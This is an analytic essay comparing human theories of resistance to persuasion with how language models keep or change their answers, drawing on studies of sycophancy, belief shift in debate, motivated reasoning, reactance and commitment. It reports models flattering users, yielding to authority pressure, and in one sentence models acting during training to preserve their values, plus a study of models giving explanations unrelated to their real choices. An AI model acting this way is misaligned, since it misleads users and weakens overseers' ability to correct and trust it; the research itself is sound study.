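# Where theories of human resistance to persuasion fail to fit language models

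## Human theories of resistance and how a language model holds a position

A person resists persuasion by keeping all or most of an attitude that someone is trying to change. Social psychologists have studied how people do this since the 1940s (Albarracín and Karan, 2022, *Resistance to Persuasion*). Their theories explain resistance by things people have, such as a self to protect, social standing and a memory of past arguments. People now also argue with large language models, which write text by predicting one piece at a time. Under pressure, a model sometimes repeats its answer and sometimes reverses it. Whether the human theories explain either outcome depends on how much of what they assume about people is also true of models.

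### Attitudes, their strength, and resistance

Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define an attitude as a person's general evaluation of something, such as a candidate, a food or a law. It works as a summary, and people often remember it after forgetting the facts and experiences that led them to it. Some psychologists argue that people construct an attitude afresh whenever they need one, but Tormala and Rucker report a general consensus that people can at least store attitudes in memory and retrieve them later.

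Attitudes also differ in strength. The usual definition, from Krosnick and Petty in 1995, identifies strong attitudes by their effects. They last, withstand attack, and guide what a person thinks and does. Erber, Hodges and Wilson cite a study of civil rights workers whose political attitudes changed little in 20 years. Strength is separate from how positive or negative an attitude is, since two people can rate a policy equally highly and one can drop the view after a single conversation while the other keeps it.

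Careful thought is one source of attitude strength. Haugtvedt and Wegener showed this in 1994 by having participants read two equally persuasive messages about building nuclear power plants, one for and one against, in either order. Participants who believed the plants might be built in their own or a neighbouring state were influenced more by the first message and produced more counterarguments to the second. Those who believed the plants would be far away were influenced more by the second message.

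In *Resistance and Persuasion*, Knowles and Linn (2004) separate two meanings of "resistance" in this literature, the outcome of not moving under pressure and the motive to oppose the pressure. A person may stay put without any wish to resist, perhaps because the message was bad, as Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) point out in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*. The outcome is the safer meaning for a comparison with machines because it assumes nothing about motives. Resistance will therefore mean keeping a position, or moving it less, when someone tries to change it, and a position will mean the answer or judgement that a person or model gives on a question. Wegener, Petty, Smoak and Fabrigar, in a chapter of Knowles and Linn's volume, argue for keeping the outcome separate from the process behind it even in people. Someone who refutes an argument and someone who dismisses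 the speaker without listening may end up with the same unchanged attitude.

### What the human theories take as the cause

Albarracín and Karan sort the motives people have when they meet an argument into accuracy, defence and social motives. The accuracy motive can lead to either persuasion or resistance, since a person who wants the truth will accept a good argument and resist a poor one. Most theories of resistance concern defence and social motives.

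One family of theories explains resistance as a response to a threat to the self. In Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, a conflict between two attitudes, or between an attitude and one's behaviour, produces an unpleasant arousal that people try to reduce. They can change their minds, or they can add a thought that makes the conflict harmless. For example, someone who likes bread might read that carbohydrates are unhealthy and decide that she seldom eats them anyway. In reactance, a related theory, the threat is the loss of one's freedom to choose.

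Commitment theories explain resistance by what a person has already said or done. Someone who has acted on a view defends it to stay consistent. Albarracín and Karan describe people who like and use a medicine, learn that it may not work, and still recommend it to others. These people's bodily responses suggest that they notice the conflict.

People also resist persuasion because they expect others to disapprove if they change their minds. Someone who gives up a view their group holds can lose standing in the group. The same concern makes people yield when the persuader is the one whose disapproval they expect.

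Albarracín and Karan consider counterarguing, or finding replies to a message, the primary way people reduce their agreement with it. Counterarguing takes effort, and some theorists add that the capacity for it declines with use. Practice helps people resist persuasion. In McGuire's inoculation experiments, people who first saw a weak attack on a belief, along with support for the belief, later resisted a full attack better. A meta-analysis of 54 studies confirmed the effect.

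Inoculation also depends on memory, because people have to retain something from the practice. *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* describes another effect that depends on memory. In its experiments, participants who resisted what they believed was a strong attack became more certain of their attitude, but only if they noticed that they had resisted. This certainty helped them resist later attacks. Fransen and colleagues review evidence that people also learn more about advertisers' tactics with age and exposure to advertising. A tendency to remember information that favours one's own side seems to matter less, since a meta-analysis found only a small and inconsistent effect.

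Knowles and Linn also describe a form of resistance they call inertia, which they compare to the drag of an anchor. The person keeps their position without distrusting the speaker, examining the argument or feeling provoked. Inertia requires the fewest assumptions about whoever is resisting, so it is the easiest of the human accounts to apply to a language model.

### Probabilities, context and weights

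A model's position on a question is a set of probabilities, one for each possible answer:

P(y | q, c; w)

This is the probability of answer y to question q, given the context c and the weights w. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in current models, that training fixes and that determine how the model responds to any text. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next word, including the developer's instructions, any documents, and the conversation so far with the model's own earlier replies.

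An ordinary conversation changes the context c but not the weights w. When a user objects to an answer, the objection joins the context, and the model computes its probabilities again from the longer text, so they may change. Researchers call this in-context learning and contrast it with in-weights learning, in which training adjusts the weights. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers one explanation of how answers can change while the weights stay fixed. According to this account, training gives the model many concepts that could underlie a text, and each new context makes some of them more probable. An argument would then change the answer by changing which concepts best fit the conversation.

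The bar in the formula means only that the text is in the model's context. Probability theory requires a reasoner to take full account of what it has been told, but *BED-LLM* (2025), a paper on models that gather information by asking questions, notes that a model often fails to do this even with the whole exchange in its context. Its beliefs can then contradict answers it received a few lines earlier.

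A small example shows what the formula describes. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, put 78 moral dilemmas to eight models and asked for a judgement from 1 to 7. One of their questions is whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm to others. For most of the models they could read the probability of each digit directly. If ℓᵢ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to digit i as the next piece of text, then

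P(i) = exp(ℓᵢ) / [exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ₇)]

The division makes the seven values add up to one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's provider does not reveal these probabilities, so for that model the researchers drew 20 separate answers and counted how often each one came up.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model starts at 5, leaning towards "acceptable". A user then argues for 3, saying that a promise is worth little if people keep it only when doing so is easy.

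| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the argument | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.98 |
| After the argument | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 4.27 |
| In a new conversation | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.98 |

The argument lowers the probability of the original answer by 0.15 and raises the probability of the answer the user wanted by 0.12. The mean moves 0.71 points towards a target two points away, or about 36% of the distance. This is a realistic shift, since Wang and Koch found that arguments this close to a model's own view closed between 30 and 50% of the gap. But 5 is still the most likely answer, so a user who asked again would probably see 5 again and conclude that the argument had failed.

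The last row shows a restart, a new conversation with nothing from earlier ones in the context. The argument is no longer in c, and w never changed, so the probabilities return exactly to where they were. Some products copy notes from past conversations into new ones, and then part of the argument may come back as text. Similarly, when Wang and Koch presented a dilemma for the second time, they had to add a line stating the model's earlier answer, since the weights held no trace of it.

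Lasting persuasion changes something stored in a person, who carries the change into later arguments. The counterpart in a model would be a change to its weights, w, which a user cannot make by chatting.

### How far and how firmly

Changes to the context alone can substantially shift a model's stated beliefs while its weights stay fixed. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned models before and after ten rounds of discussion with another model about moral dilemmas and safety. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted at a rate of 54.7% after debate and 72.7% when the other model used a deliberate persuasion technique. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 24.9% and 27.2%. These models date from 2025, and for the safety questions Geng and colleagues chose cases on which the two models initially disagreed, so the rates are weak evidence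 of how much beliefs shift in everyday use.

Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks where choosing a tool implied a stance. After debate, Claude 4 Sonnet's tool choices (40.0%) shifted more than its stated beliefs did, while GPT-5's tool choices (40.6%) shifted less than its stated beliefs did. Stated beliefs and actions are therefore separate measurements, and Geng and colleagues caution that either may differ from what the model represents internally.

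The probabilities also don't measure how firmly a model holds its position, a property that attitude strength describes in people. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured firmness with coin tosses. An ideal observer who begins with no opinion about a coin and sees k heads in n tosses should estimate the probability of heads on the next toss as (k + 1)/(n + 2). An observer who has seen one head in two tosses and another who has seen twenty in forty should both estimate 0.5. After one more head, the first observer's estimate rises to 0.6 and the second's only to 0.51, because the second had more evidence for the same position.

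Li and colleagues showed nine models the same 64 tosses, either listed one by one or summarized as totals in a sentence. They then added sixteen new tosses and used the shift in each model's answer to calculate how many observations the old evidence had counted for. For an ideal observer, the number is 64 in both cases. For the models, it ranged from 20 to 53 with the full list and from 9 to 151 with only the totals, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The number was between 58 and 67 when models reasoned in writing before answering, which put the counts into their context. Li and colleagues propose that these models re-read the text each time to judge how firmly to hold a belief, rather than keeping a count of the evidence behind it.

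Another of their experiments supports the proposal, though not for every model. They directly changed some models' internal activity so that the answer shifted without any text to support it. In two of the smaller models, the shifted answer remained after a neutral passage about a town library, but sixteen new tosses removed most of the shift. A larger model of a different design kept the shift about as well as it kept a belief based on real tosses. Coin tosses are also a narrow test, because the beliefs came from the context. A model's view of broken promises comes mainly from its weights, and firmness may work differently there.

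Even so, the human idea of strength doesn't fully fit a model. Strong attitudes in people both last over time and withstand attack, and careful thought tends to produce the two together. In a model, the fixed weights guarantee that a position lasts. Its answer to the promise question will be just as likely next month, after any number of restarts, but we can't predict from that how the answer will fare against the next objection.

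### Three questions for each mechanism

A human theory of resistance links a cause to a pattern of behaviour, but a language model may have one without the other. Applying such a theory to a model therefore requires checking whether the model has the human cause, whether it shows the same behaviour, and whether the manipulations that change the behaviour in people also change it in the model.

An invented case shows how the same behaviour can have different causes. A town councillor declares at a public meeting that an old bridge is safe. When an engineer reports cracks in it, she replies that the engineer's firm hopes to win the repair contract, and she stands by her view. In private she is worried, but the local paper has printed her words and an election is coming. A chatbot given the same facts also says that the bridge is safe and, when shown the engineer's report, replies that the firm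 has an interest in the contract.

The model behaves as the councillor did and even gives the same excuse. But suppose its training text contained thousands of public quarrels in which people who had declared a view went on to attack their critics' motives. The model would then produce such an attack because it is the likely continuation of the text, even though the model has no voters and no standing to lose. Fear for a reputation explains what the councillor did, but it explains the model's reply only indirectly, through the people who wrote the training text.

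Changing whether anyone will see the answer helps separate the two explanations. The councillor might well vote to close the bridge in a secret ballot. A researcher can tell the model that nobody will ever see its answer. If the model defends the bridge exactly as before, concern for reputation is a poor explanation. If it gives way, that explanation remains possible but unproven, because the training text may also contain people who admit in private what they denied in public. Changing the training text, or finding a process inside the model that plays the role concern for reputation plays in people, would provide stronger evidence.

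The same gap between performance and explanation appears in work on how models learn. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that a trained model can come close to the ideal predictions of probability theory in controlled tasks, but denies that this makes the training process a case of probabilistic reasoning. Wang and Koch move from performance to explanation when they call the human-like patterns in their results "inherited rather than rational". Their suggestion is plausible, but it remains a conjecture because their experiments varied the prompts but not the training data.

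### When a position ought to move

Much of the early research treated resistance as something to strengthen. McGuire wanted to protect sound beliefs that people had never had to defend, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. Health campaigners face the opposite problem with young smokers who prefer to believe that the risks are exaggerated. Whether resistance is right or harmful depends on the quality of the argument, which people can learn to judge, at least in part. In research by Sagarin and Cialdini, summarised by Knowles and Linn, people trained to resist illegitimate sources became more open to legitimate ones.

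Most of the concern about language models has been that they yield too easily. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when the evidence does not support it. It would be a mistake to reduce sycophancy by making a model harder to persuade in general. Wang and Koch warn that a model that discounts views far from its own becomes more stable but risks ignoring legitimate correction, since those views may still be true.

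In the promise question, the probabilities should shift if a user points out that the person who received the promise has since released the speaker from it, because that fact is relevant to the question. If the user instead writes that they are asking for the third time and that everyone else disagrees with the model, the probabilities should stay roughly where they were, since nothing in that message is relevant to promises.

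Measuring how much a model's answers shift is not enough to distinguish justified resistance from rigidity. When Wang and Koch argued against a model's answers to a small set of factual questions, Qwen 3.7 Max gave no additional probability to the opposing answer. This was the right result, because they had selected questions on which the models already favoured the correct side. But a model too rigid to accept any correction would have produced the same result. Telling the two apart would require giving the same model a sound correction on a question it had got wrong.

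## Ego-involvement and identity

Ego-involvement is the degree to which a position is part of a person's sense of who they are. A union organiser and a commuter may both oppose a ban on strikes, but only the organiser would feel that she had given up part of herself if she dropped the view. Social psychologists use this difference to explain why she rejects arguments that the commuter is willing to consider. On moral questions, language models also accept arguments for some positions and discount arguments for others, in a pattern that resembles the human one. Experiments have measured this pattern but have not yet shown that models have anything equivalent to the organiser's personal stake.

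### One's own position as an anchor

Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out social judgment theory in 1961. It grew out of experiments on physical judgment, in which a very heavy standard weight acted as an anchor and made other weights seem lighter. Sherif and Hovland proposed that a person's own position on an issue anchors their judgment of other opinions in the same way.

A person's latitude of acceptance is the range of positions they are willing to accept, including their own. Their latitude of rejection is the range they find objectionable, and a latitude of noncommitment may lie between the two. Researchers measure these ranges by asking participants to sort statements about an issue into piles, from most acceptable to most objectionable. Two people who choose the same favourite statement can sort the rest very differently.

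A person first judges how far a message is from their own view, which acts as an anchor and distorts the judgement. Messages they can accept seem closer than they are, and messages they reject seem further away. They then move towards a message they don't find objectionable, and they move more the further away it is. A message in the latitude of rejection has little effect or even moves them in the opposite direction, which psychologists call a boomerang effect.

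Persuasion should therefore rise with distance up to a point and then fall. Bochner and Insko found such a curve in 1966 when they gave students an article on how much sleep young people need. Most of the students thought the answer was seven or eight hours, and different versions of the article recommended anything from eight hours down to none. The article became more persuasive as the recommendation fell towards three hours and less persuasive below that.

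The more involved people are in an issue, the less a message can differ from their opinion before it starts to lose its persuasive effect. Muzafer Sherif, Carolyn Sherif and Roger Nebergall argued in 1965 that highly involved people have a wider latitude of rejection, a narrower latitude of acceptance and almost no latitude of noncommitment. Suppose a commuter and a union organiser hold the same opinion on strikes, and someone proposes banning strikes only in hospitals. The commuter may shift a little towards the proposal while the organiser dismisses it. Testing this part of the theory requires measuring or varying how much the issue matters to people, because the proposal's distance from their opinion can't explain why the two respond differently.

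### What people protect

"Involvement" covers several conditions with different effects. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, meta-analysed the available experiments and grouped them by the part of the self the issue concerned. Value-relevant involvement concerns a person's enduring values, such as the organiser's belief in workers' rights. Outcome-relevant involvement concerns a person's ability to get what they want, as when a student learns that her university plans a new exam for next year. Impression-relevant involvement concerns how a person appears to others.

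Johnson and Eagly found that value-relevant involvement made people harder to persuade, as social judgment theory predicts. Impression-relevant involvement did too, but only slightly. Outcome-relevant involvement made strong arguments more persuasive and, less consistently, weak arguments less persuasive. A student who may have to take a proposed exam, for example, has a practical reason to find out whether the case for it is good. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) cite earlier experiments that fit this account, in which the speaker's credibility mattered more to people with little involvement in the issue.

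*The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation that Eagly supervised, found that outcome-relevant involvement made people more sensitive to argument strength only if they knew little about the topic. It concludes that this kind of involvement may not change firmly established attitudes. Involvement through values is therefore the important kind for a comparison with models, since the meta-analysis found the clearest resistance there.

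The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people also protect their group membership. In his account of identity-protective reasoning, they interpret evidence so as to keep the beliefs that mark them as members. One citizen's opinion on gun control has almost no effect on crime, but she can lose friends if her group disagrees with it. Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic tested the idea in 2013 by giving participants the same task with a table of numbers about either a skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Participants misread the handgun table more often when the correct reading contradicted their political side's view.

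Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance holds that when someone threatens a person's perceived freedom to do or think something, the person feels an unpleasant arousal that motivates them to restore that freedom. One way to restore it is to adopt the opposite of the view the other person is pushing. Reactance grows with the importance of the freedom and the severity of the threat, so forceful pressure should backfire more than gentle pressure. Dillard and Shen measured reactance in 2005 with messages urging students to floss or to drink less, and concluded that it combines anger with critical thoughts about the message. Other researchers have proposed softening health messages by ending them with a reminder that the choice is the reader's.

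All of these theories explain resistance as a way to avoid a loss. The organiser could lose her values, the partisan could lose her place in the group, and the student told to floss could lose the freedom to decide for herself.

### How far eight models move

Wang and Koch designed the first of their three studies around the latitude of acceptance. They recorded each model's answer to a moral dilemma on a scale from 1 to 7, then presented the dilemma again with a reminder of that answer and an argument for a position 1 to 6 points away on the opposing side. The dilemmas' topics included runaway trolleys, scarce medical resources, punishments and everyday conflicts.

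Their two main outcomes are the changes in the probability of the model's original answer and of the answer argued for. A looser measure, which also counts movement that stops short of that answer, is the share of the gap that the model closes:

share = M / d

Here d is the distance between the model's most likely answer and the position argued for, and M is how far the mean of its probabilities moves towards that position. In the promise example, the share is 36%.

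| Model | Gap closed at distance 1–2 | Gap closed at distance 4–6 | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 7% | 3.6 (2.2–4.4) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 28% | 3.5 (3.0–4.0) |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 20% | 2.3 (2.0–4.7) |
| Qwen-2.5 | 40% | 38% | not identified |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 13% | 4.5 (3.2–4.9) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 24% | not identified |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 50% | 21% | not identified |
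| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 12% | 4.1 (3.4–4.4) |

Seven of the eight models moved 31 to 50% of the way toward the argument's position when it was close to their own. When it was four or more points away, six models moved only 7 to 24% of the way. Qwen-2.5 moved about the same share of the way at every distance, and DeepSeek-V3.2 moved a larger share when the argument was far from its own view.

To find a threshold, Wang and Koch looked at how the probability each model gave to the exact position argued for varied with distance, and estimated where the slope changed. They conclude that newer models accept a wider range of views than older ones. The evidence for this is thin, because only two of the newer models have a usable estimate, and their intervals overlap with those of the older models. Wang and Koch also quote a threshold of 4.6 for Qwen-3.7-Max, but the calculation behind it did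 not converge on the full data.

A model can close a smaller share of the gap at longer distances without resisting distant views. A model that always moved one point would close half of a two-point gap and a fifth of a five-point gap. Qwen-3.7-Max's averages imply roughly this pattern, with a shift of about one point at both short and long distances. The evidence of resistance is stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probability of its original answer fell by an average of 0.54 when the argument was two points away, 0.35 at four points and only 0.08 at six. In 157 trials at distances of four or more, it almost never gave the answer the argument recommended.

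DeepSeek-V3.2 may fit the human theory better than calling it an exception suggests. The probability it gave to the position argued for was 0.12 when that position was three points away, rose to 0.16 at four points, and fell to 0.08 at five and six. Social judgment theory predicts such a rise and fall, as in the sleep experiment, with the peak near the edge of what the listener will accept. On that reading, DeepSeek-V3.2 has a wide latitude of acceptance. But its low score at short distances rests on only 27 trials, too few to settle the question.

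Every model's average answer moved somewhat towards the argument, even when the argument was far from the model's initial position. None showed the boomerang effect that, under the theory, can occur when a message falls in the latitude of rejection.

The same pattern could have appeared if the arguments for distant positions were weaker. Wang and Koch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness and clarity without knowing the distance. Adjusting for these ratings, length and tone changed the estimated effect of distance by 3 to 19%, so argument quality is an unlikely explanation. However, if Claude has a latitude of its own, its ratings of distant arguments may partly reflect how much it agrees with them.

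The pattern did not carry over to Wang and Koch's 17 factual questions. Distance had no significant effect in three of the four models tested, while in GPT-5.4-mini the probability of the position argued for tended to rise with distance. Wang and Koch take this as a sign that the distance effect is specific to moral judgement. A simpler explanation is that the models' positions on these questions hardly shifted at any distance, so there was little movement for distance to affect.

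The results on factual questions also fit the human theory poorly. Sherif and Hovland described people with low involvement as treating an issue as a detached matter of fact, and such people would be expected to accept a wider range of views. Yet the models moved least on the factual questions. Confidence explains this better than involvement does, since someone who knows the boiling point of water can reject a wrong figure even when their identity isn't at stake.

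### Distance without involvement

Wang and Koch describe their results as a latitude of acceptance, but they varied only how far the argument was from the model's position, not how much the position mattered to the model. In the strike ban example, this is like testing the commuter with several proposals and leaving the organiser out. The study is evidence of a behaviour that involved people show, but it can't establish whether involvement causes it.

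Studies of people and of language models also differ in how they determine the latitude of acceptance. Sherif and his colleagues measured it by having people sort statements, and then used it to predict which messages would persuade them. Wang and Koch inferred it from the persuasion results, so saying that a model resisted because the argument lay outside the latitude only restates that the model resisted. A researcher could avoid this circularity by asking the model to sort the seven positions before presenting any argument. Asking the model how far away each argument seemed would test for the distorted perception that the human theory describes.

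The closest proxy for involvement in the data is extremity, since people with extreme views tend to be more involved. Extremity is how far a model's first answer is from the middle of the scale. It significantly changed the effect of distance in only three of the eight models, and the direction of the change differed among those three.

Extremity also complicates the comparison of short and long distances. A model that starts at 7 is three points from the neutral answer, so an opposing argument can be one or two points away only if the model starts nearer the middle. The high acceptance rates at short distances therefore come entirely from dilemmas on which the model had a moderate view. When Wang and Koch adjusted for extremity in a separate analysis, greater distance still went with less acceptance in seven of the eight models, significantly so in five.

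The pattern could also have a cause that doesn't involve a self. If a model's first answer reflects good evidence, a view far from that answer is more likely to be wrong than a close one, so it makes sense to discount the distant view more. This explanation is most convincing for estimates, such as the height of a mountain. It is less convincing for moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answer, but a model may apply the same habit to both. The habit could also come from training text in which people accept small corrections and dismiss large ones.

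The theory also assumes a steadier anchor than the models have. The organiser would give the same view of strikes however someone phrased the question, but a model's answer can change with the wording. Wang and Koch had GPT-4o reword 16 of the dilemmas in two ways while keeping the options the same. Across the three wordings, the models kept the same most likely answer in only 50 to 75% of dilemmas, although the order of the dilemmas along the scale stayed similar.

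### Political identity with and without a persona

Studies of political reasoning come closer to varying the stake. Psychologists distinguish between reasoning to reach an accurate conclusion and reasoning to reach a desired one, and they can push people towards either. In a 2014 study by Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, participants read about a US energy law. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation later moved towards their party's position, while those who expected to have to justify their opinion of the law did not differ from a control group.

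In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models from five developers the materials from this study and three similar ones. The other three covered fracking and carbon nanotubes, oil drilling and immigration, and tax cuts and a student bill. The original studies had more than 8,500 participants. The models received the same information, cues and questions as the participants, but no persona (an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person).

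Pate and colleagues then checked whether the conditions that raised or lowered support among people had the same effect on the models. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when people and the model put the conditions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. No model showed a strong positive correlation in any study. The highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the energy study, but the same model scored −0.26 in the study of oil drilling and immigration.

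One would expect this if the human effect depends on a political identity. Asking a model to justify its party affiliation can't make that affiliation more prominent if the model has none. Most models lean left in their answers, which is why Pate and colleagues compared them with Democratic participants where the original results were split by party. But a reminder of party loyalty evidently doesn't affect that lean the way it affects a Democrat's loyalty.

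The result is less decisive than it looks because the correlations cover every condition, including those that changed the quality of the arguments, so a model could score badly for reasons unrelated to identity. Models also declined to answer so often that only 22 of the 40 combinations of model and study had enough data. Claude Haiku 4.5 had too little data in all four studies. In the energy study, the kind of motivation cue affected how often that model and two others declined, so it influenced whether they gave an opinion rather than which opinion they gave.

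Assigning a model a persona may restore the human pattern. Pate and colleagues cite two 2025 papers on this. Dash and colleagues gave models traits such as a political affiliation or gender and reported motivated reasoning like that of people. Cho and colleagues found related effects when they assigned legal roles and goals. But when Pate and colleagues gave some of their own models demographic personas for the study of fracking and nanotubes, those models still did not reproduce the human results.

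The disagreement may come from the personas or the tasks. If assigned identities do produce motivated reasoning, the text of the prompt is enough to cause it. The model has learned how a partisan reasons and can imitate this when prompted. A model without a persona would then be able to reason like a partisan but have no standing tendency to do so.

### Does pressure backfire?

Reactance would show up as movement away from the position someone is pressing for. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) looked for movement in either direction by separating pressure from evidence. In one of its 36 scenarios, a model judges whether a patient with a respiratory illness should receive antibiotics. The evidence is a laboratory culture showing a high load of harmful bacteria. The pressure is a message from the clinic director, who wants antibiotics prescribed before a holiday closure. Each model saw the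 case with only the evidence, with only the pressure, with both and with neither.

For a probability between 0 and 100, the effect of pressure is

P = ½ [(Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) + (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀)]

Y is the model's average answer. The first subscript is 1 if the evidence is present, and the second is 1 if the pressure is. If pressure raises the answer from 50 to 58 without the evidence and from 80 to 84 with it, P is 6. In scenarios where the pressure is to reject the proposition, Guo and Cui reverse the sign, so that a positive P always means yielding to the pressure and a negative P means moving against it.

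Llama 3.1 8B had a P of −8.6 points, with a 95% interval from −13.8 to −3.5. This looks like a backfire, but it appeared only when the model reported a probability. Pressure had no clear effect when it chose between supporting, opposing and being uncertain, or when it recommended an action. Qwen3-8B yielded to pressure in its choices and recommended actions, but pressure had no clear effect on the probabilities it reported.

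The details make defiance a doubtful explanation for Llama's result. Llama moved most strongly against pressure in scenarios that pushed it to reject the proposition. In many of those scenarios, evidence against the proposition also raised Llama's reported probability. Defiance doesn't explain this second error, since a person who resents being pushed has no reason to misread a laboratory result. Llama could make both errors if it confused the probability of a statement with the strength of the case file. It was also the least consistent of the three models when Guo and Cui asked about a statement and its negation, whose probabilities should add up to 100. Its answers varied widely when they repeated the same question.

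An apparent backfire can also come from the choice of baseline. Guo and Cui first compared the pressure with a neutral-sounding message in which the director asked the panel to record whatever the materials supported. Relative to this baseline, Qwen3-8B's choices under pressure moved away from the position that the pressure favoured. Relative to a second message, which only asked to see the final decision, they moved towards that position. The first message had encouraged the model to follow the evidence, so replacing it with pressure also removed that encouragement, which changed the answers too.

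An instruction to resist pressure led to something closer to overcorrection than resistance. When Guo and Cui told Gemma 3 12B not to change its judgement merely because someone with authority wanted it to, P fell by 9.0 points, but the average size of its movement in either direction rose by 6.7 points, and some of that movement was now against the pressure. The model's reason to resist came from the instruction, whereas in Brehm's theory people resist because they want to keep their freedom. Also asking the model to update on relevant facts worked better for this model and raised its response to evidence under pressure by 23.5 points.

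None of this tests the central prediction of reactance theory, that more forceful pressure backfires more, because each scenario contained only one level of pressure. Guo and Cui use the word "reactance" only to describe the direction of movement. The models were also small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A proper test would vary the tone from a suggestion to an order while keeping the content the same, and would check whether reminding the model that the choice is its own removes the effect.

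### A trained character as an identity

The strongest case for identity in a model starts from training, because developers try to give their models a lasting character. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character the company wants the model to have, calls for a stable sense of identity that holds up against persistent pressure, role-play and manipulation. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, warns against sycophancy and sets some rules that neither users nor developers may override. To the extent that the training works, it stores the character in the weights, so every conversation begins with it.

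A trained character could make a model resist persuasion, as identity does in social judgment theory, without any feeling of threat. The organiser's identity matters to the theory because it makes her reject arguments that the commuter would accept at the same distance from their own position. If a model were much harder to argue out of its commitment to honesty than out of its opinion on the best way to organise a library, honesty would function as a value-relevant attitude, the kind Johnson and Eagly found hardest to change. In some experiments, models have also behaved during training in ways that would preserve their existing values.

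The main objection is that a model has no stake in a role that a prompt can replace. A developer can have the same model argue as a union organiser in one conversation and as an employer in the next. Its positions change with the instructions, and it loses nothing that it could try to protect. The Model Spec allows developers and users to change a model's personality within limits. A human organiser who had to become an employer would lose friends, habits and a view of her own past, and the theories attribute her resistance to the prospect of those losses.

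The objection works well against assigned personas. It is weaker against a trained character, because taking on a role doesn't always replace the values the model already had. An actor who plays a strikebreaker can remain a union member. If a model playing an unscrupulous salesman still refuses to deceive a real customer, the role has changed its manner but not the trained value. If it deceives the customer, the value depended on the prompt. Rewording a moral dilemma often changes a model's answer, as in Wang and Koch's check, but they did not choose their dilemmas to test the values that developers train most heavily.

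If a model stayed firm when its role changed, it could still be either protecting an identity or refusing certain arguments because it was trained to. A researcher could test this with tables like Kahan's, giving the model one whose correct reading counts against one of its trained values and another that presents the same numbers as results for a skin cream. A model that reasons as partisans do should misread the first table more often, while one that has only learned to hold firm should read both equally well and still keep its position.

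## Commitment to one's own earlier answer

People defend some positions because they have already chosen them. Someone who picks one of two similar flats may rate it well above the other a month later, although she has learned nothing new about either. Psychologists' explanations of this assume that the person takes the past choice to be her own. A language model's past choice is a line of text in its context, which an experimenter can delete, alter or invent. Researchers who have done this found that several models are less likely to change an answer when the context presents it as theirs, and that advice against the answer can move a model much further than it should.

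### Why people stand by a choice

Suppose the union organiser agrees to write an essay in favour of banning strikes. Dissonance theory predicts that she will soften her opinion to relieve the discomfort of having argued against it. In the classic experiments using this method, called induced compliance, opinions shifted most, or only, when participants believed they had chosen to write the essay. If the organiser's employer had told her to write it, she could attribute the essay to that order instead of changing her opinion.

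Self-perception theory predicts the same shift without assuming any discomfort. According to the theory, people infer their attitudes from what they do, much as an observer would. The organiser notices that she wrote the essay willingly and concludes that she can't be so strongly against a ban.

The evidence that choice matters is weaker than it once seemed. In *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, Vaidis and colleagues repeated a classic experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that students who wrote in favour of higher tuition fees changed their attitudes, but those who had a choice changed no more than those who had none. In a later commentary, *When Replication Fails*, the researchers consider whether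 the laboratories failed to give participants a real sense of choice.

Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to become more confident in an answer because one chose it, without any new evidence. In 2007, Jazayeri and Movshon found a form of it in perception. Their participants watched a field of moving dots, chose between two options for its direction, and then estimated the exact direction. The estimates leaned towards the option they had chosen. Stocker and Simoncelli explain this with a model of an observer who treats a choice as settled and stops keeping track of the alternatives. Such an observer loses some accuracy but saves effort and stays consistent. Other researchers think the bias protects people from regret by making them value the chosen option more and the rejected one less.

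People can defend a choice they didn't make if they believe they made it. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they preferred the face they had turned down. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 online workers compare pairs of chatbot replies and sometimes presented the rejected reply as the one they had picked. The workers missed 91% of these swaps, but some of their explanations matched the reply they had actually chosen, which suggests that they still remembered part of it.

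### Where a model's earlier answer is

A model's only record of its earlier answer is the text in its context, so deleting that text removes the record completely. People in a choice-blindness experiment, by contrast, may still partly remember what they picked.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tested this with games in which a model is supposed to hold a secret choice. If no text had established a choice, the model had none to retrieve later. When a line in the context stated that the secret choice was number 8, the model gave that number about 99.9% of its answer probability. The researchers also selected a choice by random sampling and placed it in the conversation's history. The model's later preference followed that choice in about 99% of cases, and so did its explanations. A model can therefore explain a choice with reasons that did not cause it.

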